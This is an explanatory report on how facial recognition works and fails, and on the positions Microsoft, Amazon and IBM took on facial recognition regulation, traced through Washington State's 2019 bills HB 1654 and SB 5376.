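# What Firms Supported When Facial Recognition Bills Reached Legislatures

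## Facial recognition and the choices a bill makes about it

Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces to confirm or find out who someone is. About 131 million Americans use it every day, mostly to unlock phones and banking apps. Police use it to identify people in security camera footage, and some shops use it to spot people they suspect of theft. Few American laws covered these uses in 2018, when Microsoft, one of the sellers, publicly called for legislation. Two years later, legislators in at least eleven states had introduced bills to regulate, ban or study the technology. The bills differ in a handful of choices that are hard to judge without knowing what the software does and where it goes wrong.

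### From a face to a score

A facial recognition system first finds the face in a picture. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template. The system compares two faces by computing a similarity score from their templates, and it reports a match if the score reaches a preset threshold. The network holds no list of people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe it in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* as a generic extractor of identity-related information, which is why it works on strangers. Developers train it on pairs of photos, adjusting millions of internal numbers so that two pictures of one person score high and pictures of two people score low. Each vendor picks its own scale, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the match is right.

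Legislators sometimes rely on an outdated description of facial recognition. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) describes a template as a record of landmarks, such as the distance between the eyes. Early systems worked that way, but modern templates need not correspond to any particular feature. This can matter in law, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff bill analysis, *AB 2261* (2020), points out. A statute about software that analyzes "facial features" might miss a system that stores only derived numbers, so the sponsor added "data representing facial features" to the definition.

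People put the same comparison to three uses, and most bills treat them differently.

Verification checks whether a face matches one known person. A phone does this when its owner looks at the screen to unlock it.

Identification compares an unknown face with a database of many people, called the gallery, to find out who it is, as when a detective searches for a match to a still from a shop camera. According to the British government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its police system, officers run around 25,000 such searches a month against about 19 million custody photos.

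Ongoing surveillance uses facial recognition to follow a person's movements through public places over time. A shop does this on a small scale when it recognizes the same customer at the door, in the aisles and at the till. A city with cameras on every corner could do it to everyone, and the California committee's staff worried that this could create a record of where each person went and with whom.

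Someone unlocking a phone wants the system to work and holds still for it, and the system makes one comparison. People in a detective's search or a street camera's view haven't agreed to be identified. These differences are a good reason to leave phone unlocking out of a bill, as Washington's drafters did.

### Small error rates and large databases

A facial recognition system can miss a true match or make a false match between two different people. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

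A facial recognition system that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons is accurate enough for unlocking a phone, because a thief who picks it up has a one-in-a-million chance of getting in. But if police use the same system to search 19 million photos for someone who isn't in them, a single search will produce about 19 wrong candidates, because each photo is another chance for a false match.

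The general rule comes from NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*; NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's measurement agency. If $f$ is the false match rate for one comparison and $N$ is the number of photos in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^N \approx Nf,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $Nf$ is small.

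The rule also explains how a group can be a minority in a database and still suffer most of the errors. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an invented example: a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. Out of 1,000 searches for women who are not in the gallery, about 200 would return a false match, compared with about 8 out of 1,000 for men.

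Real systems can do much better than the simple arithmetic suggests. Operators can raise the threshold, and the formula does not apply to algorithms that hold their false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a system that searched 1.6 million mugshots with a false alarm about once in 300 searches and a miss about once in 2,000. Both the search photos and the mugshots were good quality, though. Even at that false alarm rate, a stadium that screened 50,000 visitors would flag more than 160 people who were not on any list.

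Someone also has to choose the threshold for a match, and people disagree about where to set it. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition service, and the software matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, when its own guidance recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that a dangerous default is itself a problem. Both points seem right, and they suggest that a law about accuracy leaves out much of what determines accuracy if it ignores settings.

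Police often use no threshold. They configure the system to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, for an officer to look through. When the person is not in the gallery, all 50 are wrong. The officer then has to reject them all, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at this task. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a bad face match. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail because of a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. Many bills therefore require meaningful human review, under which a trained person able to change the outcome must oversee decisions based on a match.

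### What NIST found in 2019, and what its tests show now

In these years, legislators most often quoted a study by Grother and colleagues, which NIST published in December 2019. The researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor below 3. With good application photos, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. On American mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men, and the old and the very young had more than the middle-aged.

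There were exceptions. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause. Some of the most accurate identification algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches. Opponents of Washington's 2020 bill therefore overgeneralized when they told legislators that error rates for people of color were 100 times higher. That figure was the top of a range for one kind of error. A seller who quoted only the exceptions would be equally misleading.

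Accuracy has since improved a great deal, but some gaps between demographic groups remain. Using NIST's March 2025 verification figures, the Federation of American Scientists calculated that the ten best systems, on average, falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans and women 4.6 times as often as men. The federation acknowledges that small subgroups make the ratios noisy and that mislabeled photos can be counted as false matches. It also reports that the chief scientist of one leading vendor put the racial gap in practice at about 1.5 times.

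NIST reported in December 2025 that leading identification algorithms are very accurate but generally still have uneven error rates across demographic groups, though some have fixed this since 2019. In its examples, one algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, while another's rates stayed within a factor of three. Part of the larger gap reflects the test gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian women. Sharper cameras will not remove the rest, because false match rates differ between groups even with good photos (NIST, *FRTE Demographics*). In newer results, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported first place in every mugshot category, including a search of 12 million identities, and a top-tier result for how evenly its false alarms are distributed across groups.

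Buyers do not always use the best algorithm or the best setting. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police used for their custody photos. It found the right person more than 99% of the time when that person was in the gallery. But at a lower setting, the false alarm rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Police forces had lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The government has since bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

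### Who sells it

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out face matching over the internet as one service among hundreds. Suppliers to police and border agencies, including IDEMIA, Japan's NEC, and Cognitec, whose algorithm the British police used, sell systems that agencies build into their own databases. Specialist developers such as Rank One Computing (now ROC), Paravision and Innovatrics do little besides facial recognition. Clearview AI is also a specialist, but its main asset is its gallery of images. It had copied about three billion images from the web by early 2020 and now claims more than 70 billion.

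Biometric Update counted more than 350 algorithms in NIST's verification test in March 2026 (*Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). Entry is voluntary, so a police department can buy a product that NIST has never tested.

### What a bill has to settle

Drafters first decide whether to stop the technology or allow it with safeguards. A moratorium bill stops some or all uses for a set period or until stated conditions are met. California's AB 1215, passed in 2019, barred police from using face recognition with body cameras for three years. A safeguards bill allows use subject to requirements such as reports, testing, training, human review or warrants, and Washington's Senate Bill 6280 of 2020 had all of these. Such a bill assumes that agencies will use the technology. Community groups in Washington objected to that assumption and wanted a say in "if, not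 just how" agencies would use it.

Bills also differ in whom they bind. Washington's covered state and local agencies. California's AB 2261, from the same year, covered businesses too and required consent before a shop could enroll a customer's face, except in cases of suspected serious crime. A law that bound only the police would not have covered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose stores wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

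AB 2261 required a warrant for ongoing surveillance, with a 48-hour grace period in an emergency. The most common police use of facial recognition is running a single photo through a mugshot database. That doesn't track anyone over time, so a clause like this doesn't require a warrant for it.

Testing clauses differ in whether the agency, a government laboratory or outsiders test the system. An independent testing clause requires vendors to let outsiders check the product for accuracy and differences between groups. Washington's version also required vendors to plan a fix if a valid test found unfair differences, but critics at the hearing pointed out that nobody had to approve the plan.

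A private right of action lets an injured person sue. Without one, enforcement depends on a public official, who has limited staff and other priorities. AB 2261 gave enforcement to the state Attorney General alone, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional. Someone whom a shop had enrolled in a facial recognition system without consent could complain to that office but could not sue under the bill.

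Last, a bill may leave the rules of lower levels of government in place or preempt them, which means canceling or blocking them. Congress can preempt state rules, and states can preempt city rules. With preemption, a bill that adds protections in most places can remove them in a city that already has a ban.

### From committee to signature

In an American legislature, a member introduces a bill in one chamber, and leaders send it to a committee on its subject, which holds a hearing. Companies and advocacy groups testify there or sign in for or against the bill, and staff write an analysis. The hearing records and staff analyses are the main source of recorded positions, meaning stances on a specific bill that someone can look up later.

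The committee can then let the bill die, pass it or amend it, and amendments can change it a lot. Senate Bill 6280 had already passed Washington's Senate when a House committee took it up in February 2020. The Senate text listed circumstances in which agencies could use face recognition for ongoing surveillance. The House committee struck the list, barred all surveillance without a warrant, and told agencies already using the technology to suspend it until they complied. It approved the amended bill 7 to 2. A company that backed the Senate's text did not necessarily back the House committee's, so a record of its position needs to include the date and the version of the bill.

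After committee, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber goes through the same steps. If the two pass different texts, one can accept the other's, or a conference committee with members from both can write a compromise, which both chambers vote on, usually without amendments. Conference negotiations are short and mostly private, and they can remove or restore whole provisions. The governor, or the President for a bill in Congress, then signs or vetoes the bill. Washington's governor signed Senate Bill 6280 on March 31, 2020, making Washington the first state with a comprehensive law on government use of facial recognition.

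## Listing what firms asked for before the bills were written

Judging whether a company supported the regulation it called for requires a list of what it asked for. Each entry should name who would have to do what, and note whether the company wanted a law to require it or only recommended it. Some calls for regulation are too vague to list. In September 2019, Amazon's founder and chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told reporters that "good regulation in this arena would be very welcome," according to GeekWire. Almost any bill would have been consistent with that statement, while Microsoft's requests were much more specific.

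Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, first called for government regulation in a July 2018 post that mostly raised questions, seven or eight by his later recollection. He gave his answers on December 6 in a second post, Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, and in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that Microsoft helps fund, transcribed in Brookings's *Facial Recognition* (2018). Smith wanted governments to start passing laws in 2019. Otherwise, he argued, companies that turned down harmful sales would lose business to companies that accepted them. He named three problems for legislators to address: bias, lost privacy, and government surveillance that threatens democratic freedoms.

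### Bias: documentation, testing and human review

Smith wanted the law to make sellers document what their systems can and cannot do, in terms that customers and consumers understand. He also wanted a clause on independent testing that left testers free to publish their results. A company that sold its service over the internet would have to give testers an interface for sending photos and receiving matches.

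He was thinking of companies that had not submitted their algorithms to NIST, which had just tested 127 algorithms from 45 developers. Microsoft had submitted its algorithms, and they ranked at or near the top. The clause would therefore have placed little burden on Microsoft while exposing competitors that had stayed out, though buyers would still have benefited.

Smith thought this clause needed to pass in only one important state, because a company that opened its system to testers there would in effect open it everywhere. He also expected a state or a city to act before Congress did. Microsoft's sincerity could therefore be checked in state capitals, where Smith said the company was already helping legislators with drafting.

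The proposal did not say what a seller would have to do after a bad test. At Brookings the moderator asked Smith whether the law should set a minimum accuracy, and what recourse a misidentified person should have. Smith wanted to see whether better-informed buyers would solve the problem within a couple of years. If they didn't, he said, "then we may need more protections." He did not name any recourse for a misidentified person.

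In the meantime, Smith wanted the law to require meaningful human review before organizations made final decisions in "consequential" cases, such as those that risked bodily or emotional harm or affected someone's fundamental rights. The post describes these as cases that affect "consumers," which leaves room to argue about whether a suspect in a police search counts, though the category sounds broad. His last item on bias was a reminder that discrimination laws still apply to people who use facial recognition, which adds no new duty.

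### Privacy: a sign at the door

Smith asked for two privacy rules. Organizations that use facial recognition to identify consumers would have to post a conspicuous notice. The law would then treat anyone who entered the premises or kept using a website with such a notice as having consented.

The consent rule Microsoft supported requires a shop only to post a sign. It mainly protects the shop, since a customer who walked past the sign could no longer say that she had never agreed. California's AB 2261, by contrast, required the shop to get consent, so it would be a mistake to record only that "Microsoft supported consent."

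Smith acknowledged that consumer groups wanted more and that European law already required more. He suggested that the United States take one quick step and learn from it. When the moderator asked about a rule against reusing face data for new purposes, Smith said Microsoft had thought about it and "offered a more limited step."

### Democratic freedoms: a court order for following someone

Smith's strictest proposal would let police use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of "specified individuals" in public places only with a court order, or in an emergency that put someone at risk of death or serious injury. Courts would normally require probable cause, the standard for search warrants, though Smith allowed for narrow exceptions such as finding missing people. He argued that faces deserve the same protection as phones and based the proposal on *Carpenter v. United States*, in which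 the Supreme Court held in June 2018 that the government generally needs a warrant to get someone's phone location records.

The rule Microsoft asked for, like the warrant clause in AB 2261, would not cover a one-time search of a mugshot database. A bill could therefore meet Microsoft's demand and still leave the most common police use of facial recognition without judicial oversight.

### What Microsoft promised to do itself

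Smith also announced six principles for Microsoft's own conduct: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Microsoft aimed to have them in operation by the end of March 2019. They cover much the same subjects as the proposed laws but are often weaker. For instance, Smith wanted the law to require notice in shops, while Microsoft promised only to "encourage" its private customers to provide notice and get consent. On human review, it promised to encourage and help customers to keep an appropriate level of human control.

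Two of Microsoft's promises were firmer. It would ban unlawful discrimination in its terms of service, and it would not deploy the technology where it judged that surveillance would put democratic freedoms at risk. Claims Journal (2019) reported in April that the company had turned down one sale because Smith thought it would suppress freedom of assembly, and had agreed to supply an American prison. The principles did not rule out sales to police. Google had gone further in December 2018, when it promised not to sell its facial recognition products until it had policies to prevent harm.

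Civil liberties groups wanted a firmer promise from Microsoft. In a January 2019 letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019), a coalition of them asked the company not to provide its face recognition product to governments at all.

### The reply from the ACLU of Washington

Five days after Smith's post, the ACLU of Washington, the ACLU's affiliate in Microsoft's home state, replied with *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018). The group agreed with him about the dangers of facial recognition. Its main complaint was that he took the technology's spread for granted, when the public should first decide whether it wanted the technology at all.

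The group also objected to each of his remedies. On bias, it argued that better testing would miss the main harm, because even an accurate system would search databases that reflect decades of unequal policing and so direct more police attention to the same communities. On privacy, it pointed out that a notice gives no choice to someone whose neighborhood has only one grocery store. On surveillance, it said police had often ignored similar limits in laws passed after the September 11 attacks, though it cited no particular case.

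The sharpest objection came from the ACLU of Washington, which feared that the government could still scan everyone in public without suspicion because Smith's rule limited only the tracking of specified individuals. Smith probably did not intend that, since he had warned in the same post about governments following "everyone everywhere." But his wording, which legislators would be working from, does not clearly prevent it.

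The ACLU of Washington asked Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments and to join its call for a federal moratorium on government use. Smith's post had not mentioned a moratorium, which left his position unclear. In January 2019, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who studies bias in face analysis software, asked him about a moratorium on police use. He declined to support one, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*.

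### Amazon put the duties on its customers

Amazon published its guidelines in February 2019, in Amazon Web Services' *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. Michael Punke, the cloud division's head of public policy, began by defending its Rekognition service. Outside groups had used it improperly in their tests, he wrote, and in more than two years Amazon had not received a single report of misuse by police. He nevertheless supported a national law and offered these guidelines to its drafters:

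- Users should follow existing law, including civil rights law.
- Police should have a person review a match before they interview or detain anyone, and should never act on a match alone.
- Police should use a 99% confidence threshold when they identify people.
- Police should publish regular reports on how they use the technology.
- Public and commercial places should post notices when they combine facial recognition with video surveillance.

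Nearly all of these duties fall on the people who use the software. Punke supported standardized tests by NIST and others, but he did not propose a law requiring sellers to take part. On court orders for ongoing surveillance, he noted only that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, may apply in some circumstances. Several of the guidelines were only advice. Amazon "recommended" the 99% threshold and "encouraged" police reports, so a bill that left out both would not clearly have contradicted the company's position.

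Amazon's recommended 99% threshold shows why the difference between advice and law matters. In Frontline's *Andy Jassy*, a September 2019 interview with the head of Amazon's cloud division, the interviewer described spending time with a police department that ignored the guidance and looked at five possible matches instead. Jassy replied that the vast majority of the departments Amazon knew about followed its guidance, and that the company talked to those that didn't. He also said he didn't think Amazon knew how many departments were using facial recognition. That makes the absence of misuse reports weak evidence against misuse. People whom police wrongly investigated often wouldn't know that a face match was involved, so they couldn't report it.

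Jassy had been firmer about the need for a law in June, at a technology conference that CRN's *Andy Jassy* covered. He wanted federal rules with "real ramifications" for misuse and wished the government would hurry, because otherwise there would be 50 different laws in 50 states. He did not say whether a federal law should preempt the state ones, but it would have to do so to solve his problem. Without preemption, it would add another set of rules.

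Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington welcomed Jassy's remarks but worried about what kind of law Amazon would propose. Hellmann (2019) reported in *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology* that Narayan wanted the communities most at risk to have a chance to refuse government use before anyone discussed safeguards. Jassy was not offering that choice. In the September interview, he rejected a proposal to stop sales to police until there was public oversight, comparing it to banning computers because hackers misuse them.

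Five days after that interview, Bezos said that Amazon's policy team was working on facial recognition regulation and that he didn't want to "put the brakes on" a technology with good uses. In *Jeff Bezos brazenly admits Amazon wants to write its own facial recognition laws* (2019), the campaign group Fight for the Future called the industry's requests for regulation a trap, meant to speed up adoption through weak rules. Bezos had said too little to confirm or refute that, so it would have to be judged by what Amazon did once there was a bill.

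### IBM's "precision regulation"

IBM published its proposals in November 2019, after several American cities had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and her colleague Ryan Hagemann argued against such bans in IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*. They wanted rules that varied with the use and the user, so that a phone and a police body camera would not face the same restrictions. Montgomery explained the motive to Axios in *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019), saying that without public trust, "you're going to see calls for bans."

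IBM proposed a stronger consent rule than Microsoft did. Organizations would generally need a person's consent before using facial recognition to authenticate their identity, and social media platforms would need express opt-in consent before scanning photos for a user's face. But IBM used "authentication" to mean verification, the use that worries people least. For a billboard that guesses a passer-by's age or mood, IBM proposed requiring only a notice.

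For police, IBM wanted the Justice Department or state attorneys general to require regular public reports, and it wanted a person to validate results "at appropriate points" in an investigation. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, IBM also wanted the US government to add facial recognition, especially identification systems, to its existing export restrictions on fingerprint and voice identification equipment.

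Montgomery and Hagemann also wrote that no society should tolerate facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. This is the strongest statement in the piece, but they did not define mass surveillance or include a ban among their specific provisions. A city could run facial identification on every street camera, publish its reports and have officers check the matches, and still comply with everything IBM listed for police.

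### Reading the gaps

None of the three companies asked for a pause, and none proposed a private right of action. IBM came closest to discussing enforcement, saying that companies that broke the consent rules should face "the full force of regulatory enforcement," which suggests action by public officials rather than lawsuits. A company that didn't mention a measure has not necessarily opposed it, so its entry should stay blank until it takes a position on an actual bill.

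Microsoft did not say in December 2018 whether a state law should cancel local bans, but no American city had one yet. San Francisco's ban was still a proposal when Amazon published its guidelines two months later, as GeekWire noted at the time. IBM criticized the bans but did not ask a higher level of government to cancel them.

The table lists the demands the three companies had made by the end of 2019. A dash means a company had proposed nothing on that point.

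| Demand | Microsoft | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of limits | Required of sellers | – | – |
| Outside testing | Required of sellers | Supported, no legal duty | – |
| Human review | Before consequential decisions | Before police act on a match | At "appropriate points" in police work |
| Police reports | – | Encouraged | Required |
| Match threshold | – | 99% recommended for police | – |
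| Notice | Required | Supported | Required |
| Consent | Implied by entering | – | Required for authentication |
| Court order for ongoing surveillance | Required, except in emergencies | – | – |
| Export controls | – | – | Required |
| Pause in police use | Declined to support | Rejected a halt to police sales | –, but opposed blanket bans |
| Private right of action | – | – | – |
| Preemption of state or local rules | – | –, but objected to 50 state laws | –, but criticized city bans |

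## Finding a firm's recorded position: Washington State, 2019

In January 2019, Washington legislators introduced two rival bills, giving Microsoft and Amazon an early chance to act on their calls for regulation. House Bill 1654, which the ACLU had drafted according to a Wired story relayed by Biometric Update, would have stopped government use of facial recognition until the state met certain conditions. Senate Bill 5376, a general privacy bill called the Washington Privacy Act, would have allowed the technology with safeguards. Neither became law. Several vendors took positions on the bills, but finding a firm's name on a list isn't enough to determine its position.

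### Where to look

After a committee hearing in Washington, nonpartisan staff publish a bill report that lists each witness as supporting, opposing or "Other." The report also names people who signed in but did not speak. It summarizes the testimony on each side without saying who made which argument. A reader can often tell who said what when there are two witnesses, but mostly has to guess when there are thirteen. A company's name is also easy to miss when the sign-in list is long. Nearly 81,000 people signed in on a single tax bill in February 2026, according to the Bellevue Chamber's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026).

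Letters are more exact, because the writers choose their own words and usually name the version they mean. In March 2019, six consumer groups sent a House committee a letter, posted as Consumer Federation of America's *Protecting Consumer Data (ITED v. 4)* (2019). They marked it "OPPOSE" and specified the fourth draft from the House Innovation, Technology and Economic Development Committee (ITED). They added that this draft avoided some of the worst problems of the Senate's text, which they also opposed.

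Lobbying filings are good evidence that a company spent money on a subject but weaker evidence of what it wanted, because a filing that names a bill may not show the company's position or which draft it applied to.

Trade associations represent many companies, so their positions belong in a separate entry. In March 2021 the lobbying group TechNet, whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon, urged legislators to pass that year's version of the Washington Privacy Act. A month later it urged them to reject the bill because a House committee chair had added a limited right to sue, GeekWire reported. TechNet's positions are some evidence of what its members could agree on, but not of what each member wanted.

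### Five grades

A firm's position on a bill can go into one of five grades:

- Support: the firm wants legislators to pass the text in front of them.
- Support if amended: it would back the bill with changes that it names.
- Neutral: it takes part but does not favor either outcome.
- Oppose: it wants legislators to reject the text in front of them.
- Silent: it had a reason to care about the bill but left no trace of a view.

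The second and fourth grades are easy to confuse, since opponents often suggest changes too. A firm opposes the current text if, without its changes, it would rather have no law. By this test, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington, D.C. advocacy group, clearly opposed the text. Its February letter to a Senate committee, *Necessary Changes to the Washington Privacy Act (Substitute SB 5376)* (2019), has a constructive title, but the group asked the committee not to advance the bill without significant changes.

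"Other" is a heading on a witness list and does not correspond to any one grade of support. In 2020, a witness from the state Attorney General's Office who had chosen it for a later version of the privacy bill explained that her office supported passing privacy legislation, but "we are unable to effectively enforce this bill as currently written" (The Nexus, 2020). Her position was close to support if amended. By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit backed by the privacy officers of more than 150 companies, used the word "neutral" for its position on Senate Bill 5376 in its letter, *FPF Comments to WA House ITED on SB 5376* (2019).

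Each entry should note the date, the version of the bill, and the kind of evidence. A company's own testimony is better evidence than a legislator's description of what the company asked for.

### House Bill 1654 and the witness listed as "Other"

The original version of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1654* (2019) would have barred state and local agencies from obtaining or using a facial recognition system until three conditions were met. First, the Attorney General had to certify that outside testers had checked the five most widely sold systems under real operating conditions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. Then a 15-person task force from communities affected by surveillance had to report on the likely consequences. Finally, the legislature had to pass a new law restricting use.

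The testing condition would have been hard to meet. With enough photos, a tester can find a statistically significant difference between almost any two groups, even if the difference is too small to matter. One poor system among the five would also have kept the moratorium in place for the other four. The moratorium might never have ended, though supporters could answer that agencies shouldn't use systems with measurable gaps.

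The bill's permanent rules would also have required agencies to get a warrant before monitoring public spaces with facial recognition, and banned them from using it on footage from police body cameras. Courts could not have admitted evidence from illegal use. Anyone an agency had illegally subjected to the technology could have sued for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 per violation, whichever was greater.

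The ITED committee heard the bill on February 6. Staff listed the ACLU of Washington and the Council on American-Islamic Relations in support, and a police chiefs' association and a bankers' group as opposed. They listed two witnesses under "Other," Beau Perschbacher of the state Department of Licensing and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft.

Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) summarizes the testimony under that heading in two parts. One is about driver's licenses and must be Perschbacher's. The other, which by elimination is Crampton's, praises uses such as reuniting missing children with their families and calls for rules that allow good uses and limit harmful ones. It concludes that the bill fails to do this "because it blocks many positive uses of facial recognition technology." Biometric Update confirms the attribution, citing a Wired report that a Microsoft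 attorney made this argument at the hearing and that Microsoft was lobbying against the bill.

Microsoft therefore counts as an opponent of the bill. A count of only the names under "Opposed" would have missed the best-known vendor in the state. Microsoft's label was not exactly false, since Crampton supported regulation in general, but the bill was a moratorium and Microsoft wanted legislators to reject it. The bill included stricter forms of two things Microsoft had asked for in December, outside testing and court approval for surveillance.

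### Two rewrites

On February 22 the ITED committee replaced the bill's text. Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019) no longer required agencies to stop using facial recognition while the tests and the report were pending. It required only that they follow the state's existing rules on biometric data, which require notice and consent. According to the staff's background note, those rules exclude information derived from photographs, so they may not have applied to most police searches. The committee also changed "warrant" to "probable cause," which would have let officers make the judgment without going to a judge. It added police and vendors to the task force and kept the body camera ban and the right to sue.

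Four days later Mark Streuli of Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police, testified against the bill before the Appropriations Committee. By then the bill no longer included the moratorium, so he was opposing a much milder text than the one Crampton had criticized. The summary of opposing testimony includes an objection to keeping facial recognition evidence out of criminal trials. It also includes a remark about companies being proud of the tools they give to police, which presumably came from Streuli, since the only other opponent represented sheriffs and police chiefs.

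On February 28 the Appropriations Committee struck nearly everything from the bill. Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019) kept only a rule that an officer may not use a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause, though the officer may combine it with other evidence. Police who opposed the bill had already told legislators that they treat a match as a lead, much like an anonymous tip, and Amazon had advised police never to act on a match alone. Putting that advice into law would have had some value, but a match can contaminate the evidence that follows it. If the software picks out a man who looks like the suspect, a witness may well pick him out of a set of photos too.

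Representative Cindy Ryu, the bill's main sponsor, was one of three committee members who declined to recommend the committee's version. House leaders received the bill on March 1 and did not bring it to a vote that year, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1654*. An identical Senate bill never got a hearing. The committee wrote the final text after the last hearing, so no vendor testified on it, and it would be wrong to say that Microsoft or Motorola opposed the rule that remained.

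### Senate Bill 5376 and Microsoft's list

Senator Reuven Carlyle, a Seattle Democrat, introduced the Washington Privacy Act on January 18. Most of it concerned consumers' rights to see, correct and delete the data that large companies hold about them. Four days later Julie Brill, Microsoft's head of privacy and regulatory affairs, testified that the bill "represents a thoughtful approach," according to GeekWire.

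The facial recognition sections very closely followed the requests that Brad Smith had published in December. The version that went to the House, Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute Senate Bill 5376* (2019), included his rules on documentation, human review and consent by a sign at the door. It also included the court order rule for "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals," wording that the ACLU of Washington had criticized as too narrow.

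The independent testing clause applied to vendors that offered facial recognition as an online service for developers, as Microsoft and Amazon did. It might not have covered a supplier whose software ran only on a police department's own computers. Like Smith's proposal, the clause did not require vendors to fix the problems testers found.

The bill required human review for certain decisions, including those about criminal justice, but it exempted state and local governments from the whole chapter containing that requirement. The police were therefore subject only to the surveillance rule, and the bill did not require anyone to check the matches from their mugshot searches.

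The bill also contained clauses that were not on Microsoft's December list. It ruled out a private right of action and left enforcement to the Attorney General, who had to give companies 30 days to correct a violation before acting. It also preempted local rules on how companies process personal data, though a city's ban on its own police using facial recognition would probably have survived, since the chapter did not cover governments. Microsoft's entries on lawsuits and preemption, previously blank, can now read "supported a bill containing this." That is a weaker claim than "asked for this," because companies sometimes accept clauses they would not have written.

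### Amazon's requests

Amazon does not appear on any of the witness lists for the two bills. Its position is known mainly from Carlyle, who told Insurance Journal in February 2019 that the company had asked for clarifications and changes, including to the testing clause. He thought that Amazon had "a deep skepticism and concern about meaningful restrictions," but that it also hoped to reach a point where it could support the bill. Amazon declined to say whether it would. In the same article, Smith compared a company that opposed outside testing to a carmaker objecting to tests of its airbags.

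A few weeks later, Carlyle told Wired that Amazon's suggestions were minor adjustments. The two accounts may differ because they describe different stages of the talks, or because Carlyle, as the sponsor, wanted to sound close to a deal. The testing clause did not change, and its wording is the same in the House counterpart as introduced, Washington State Legislature's *HB 1854*, and in both Senate rewrites. The best entry for Amazon is "support if amended," based on Carlyle's word because there is no testimony from Amazon.

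### What the Senate took out

Carlyle's committee approved a rewritten bill on February 14. In Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5376* (2019), staff list among the changes a requirement that companies get consent before they use facial recognition in premises open to the public. The original bill had already required consent, and not only in physical premises, so the rewrite narrowed the duty.

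It also removed the condition, preserved in HB 1854, that a sign counted as consent only if consumers also had some means of exercising a choice about facial recognition. Without that condition, consumers could refuse only by staying outside. The Center for Democracy & Technology told the next Senate committee that the bill's protections against commercial facial recognition were "now nonexistent." The Center was right about consent but exaggerated overall, since the testing and human review clauses remained.

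Microsoft testified in support of the rewritten bill on February 27. The ACLU of Washington, which staff had listed under "Other" in January, was now opposed. So was Motorola Solutions, probably for opposite reasons. The summary of the opposing testimony includes both the criticism that the facial recognition sections are "dangerously permissive" and the complaint that the warrant requirement is unattainable. Counting opponents is therefore a poor way to judge whether a bill is too strict or too weak. Axon, which makes police body cameras, was listed under "Other," but Biometric Update, again citing Wired, reported that Axon had opposed the bill and told lawmakers that the bill could block its new technology.

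The Senate passed the bill 46 to 1 on March 6.

### How Microsoft came to oppose its own bill

In the House, the ITED committee considered a much stricter replacement. Its March 22 hearing covered both texts, and staff listed Microsoft's Ryan Harkins "in support." The supporters were backing the Senate's text. In their summarized testimony, they said the Senate bill struck the right balance on facial recognition, while the replacement set "an impossible standard by requiring consent beyond public notice." The summary covers six people, including one from RealNetworks, a Seattle company that also sold facial recognition software, so the objection may not have been Microsoft's. But recording only that Microsoft supported the bill before the House committee would wrongly suggest that it backed the replacement.

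The committee approved its own version on April 3 by 5 votes to 4. According to Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2SSB 5376* (2019), it required:

- independent tests showing no variation in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age before a company used the technology
- consumers' consent before a company collected any facial recognition data
- a complete end to companies' use of facial recognition for profiling or for decisions with legal effects
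- a warrant naming an individual, for a limited time, before government surveillance in public, except in an emergency.

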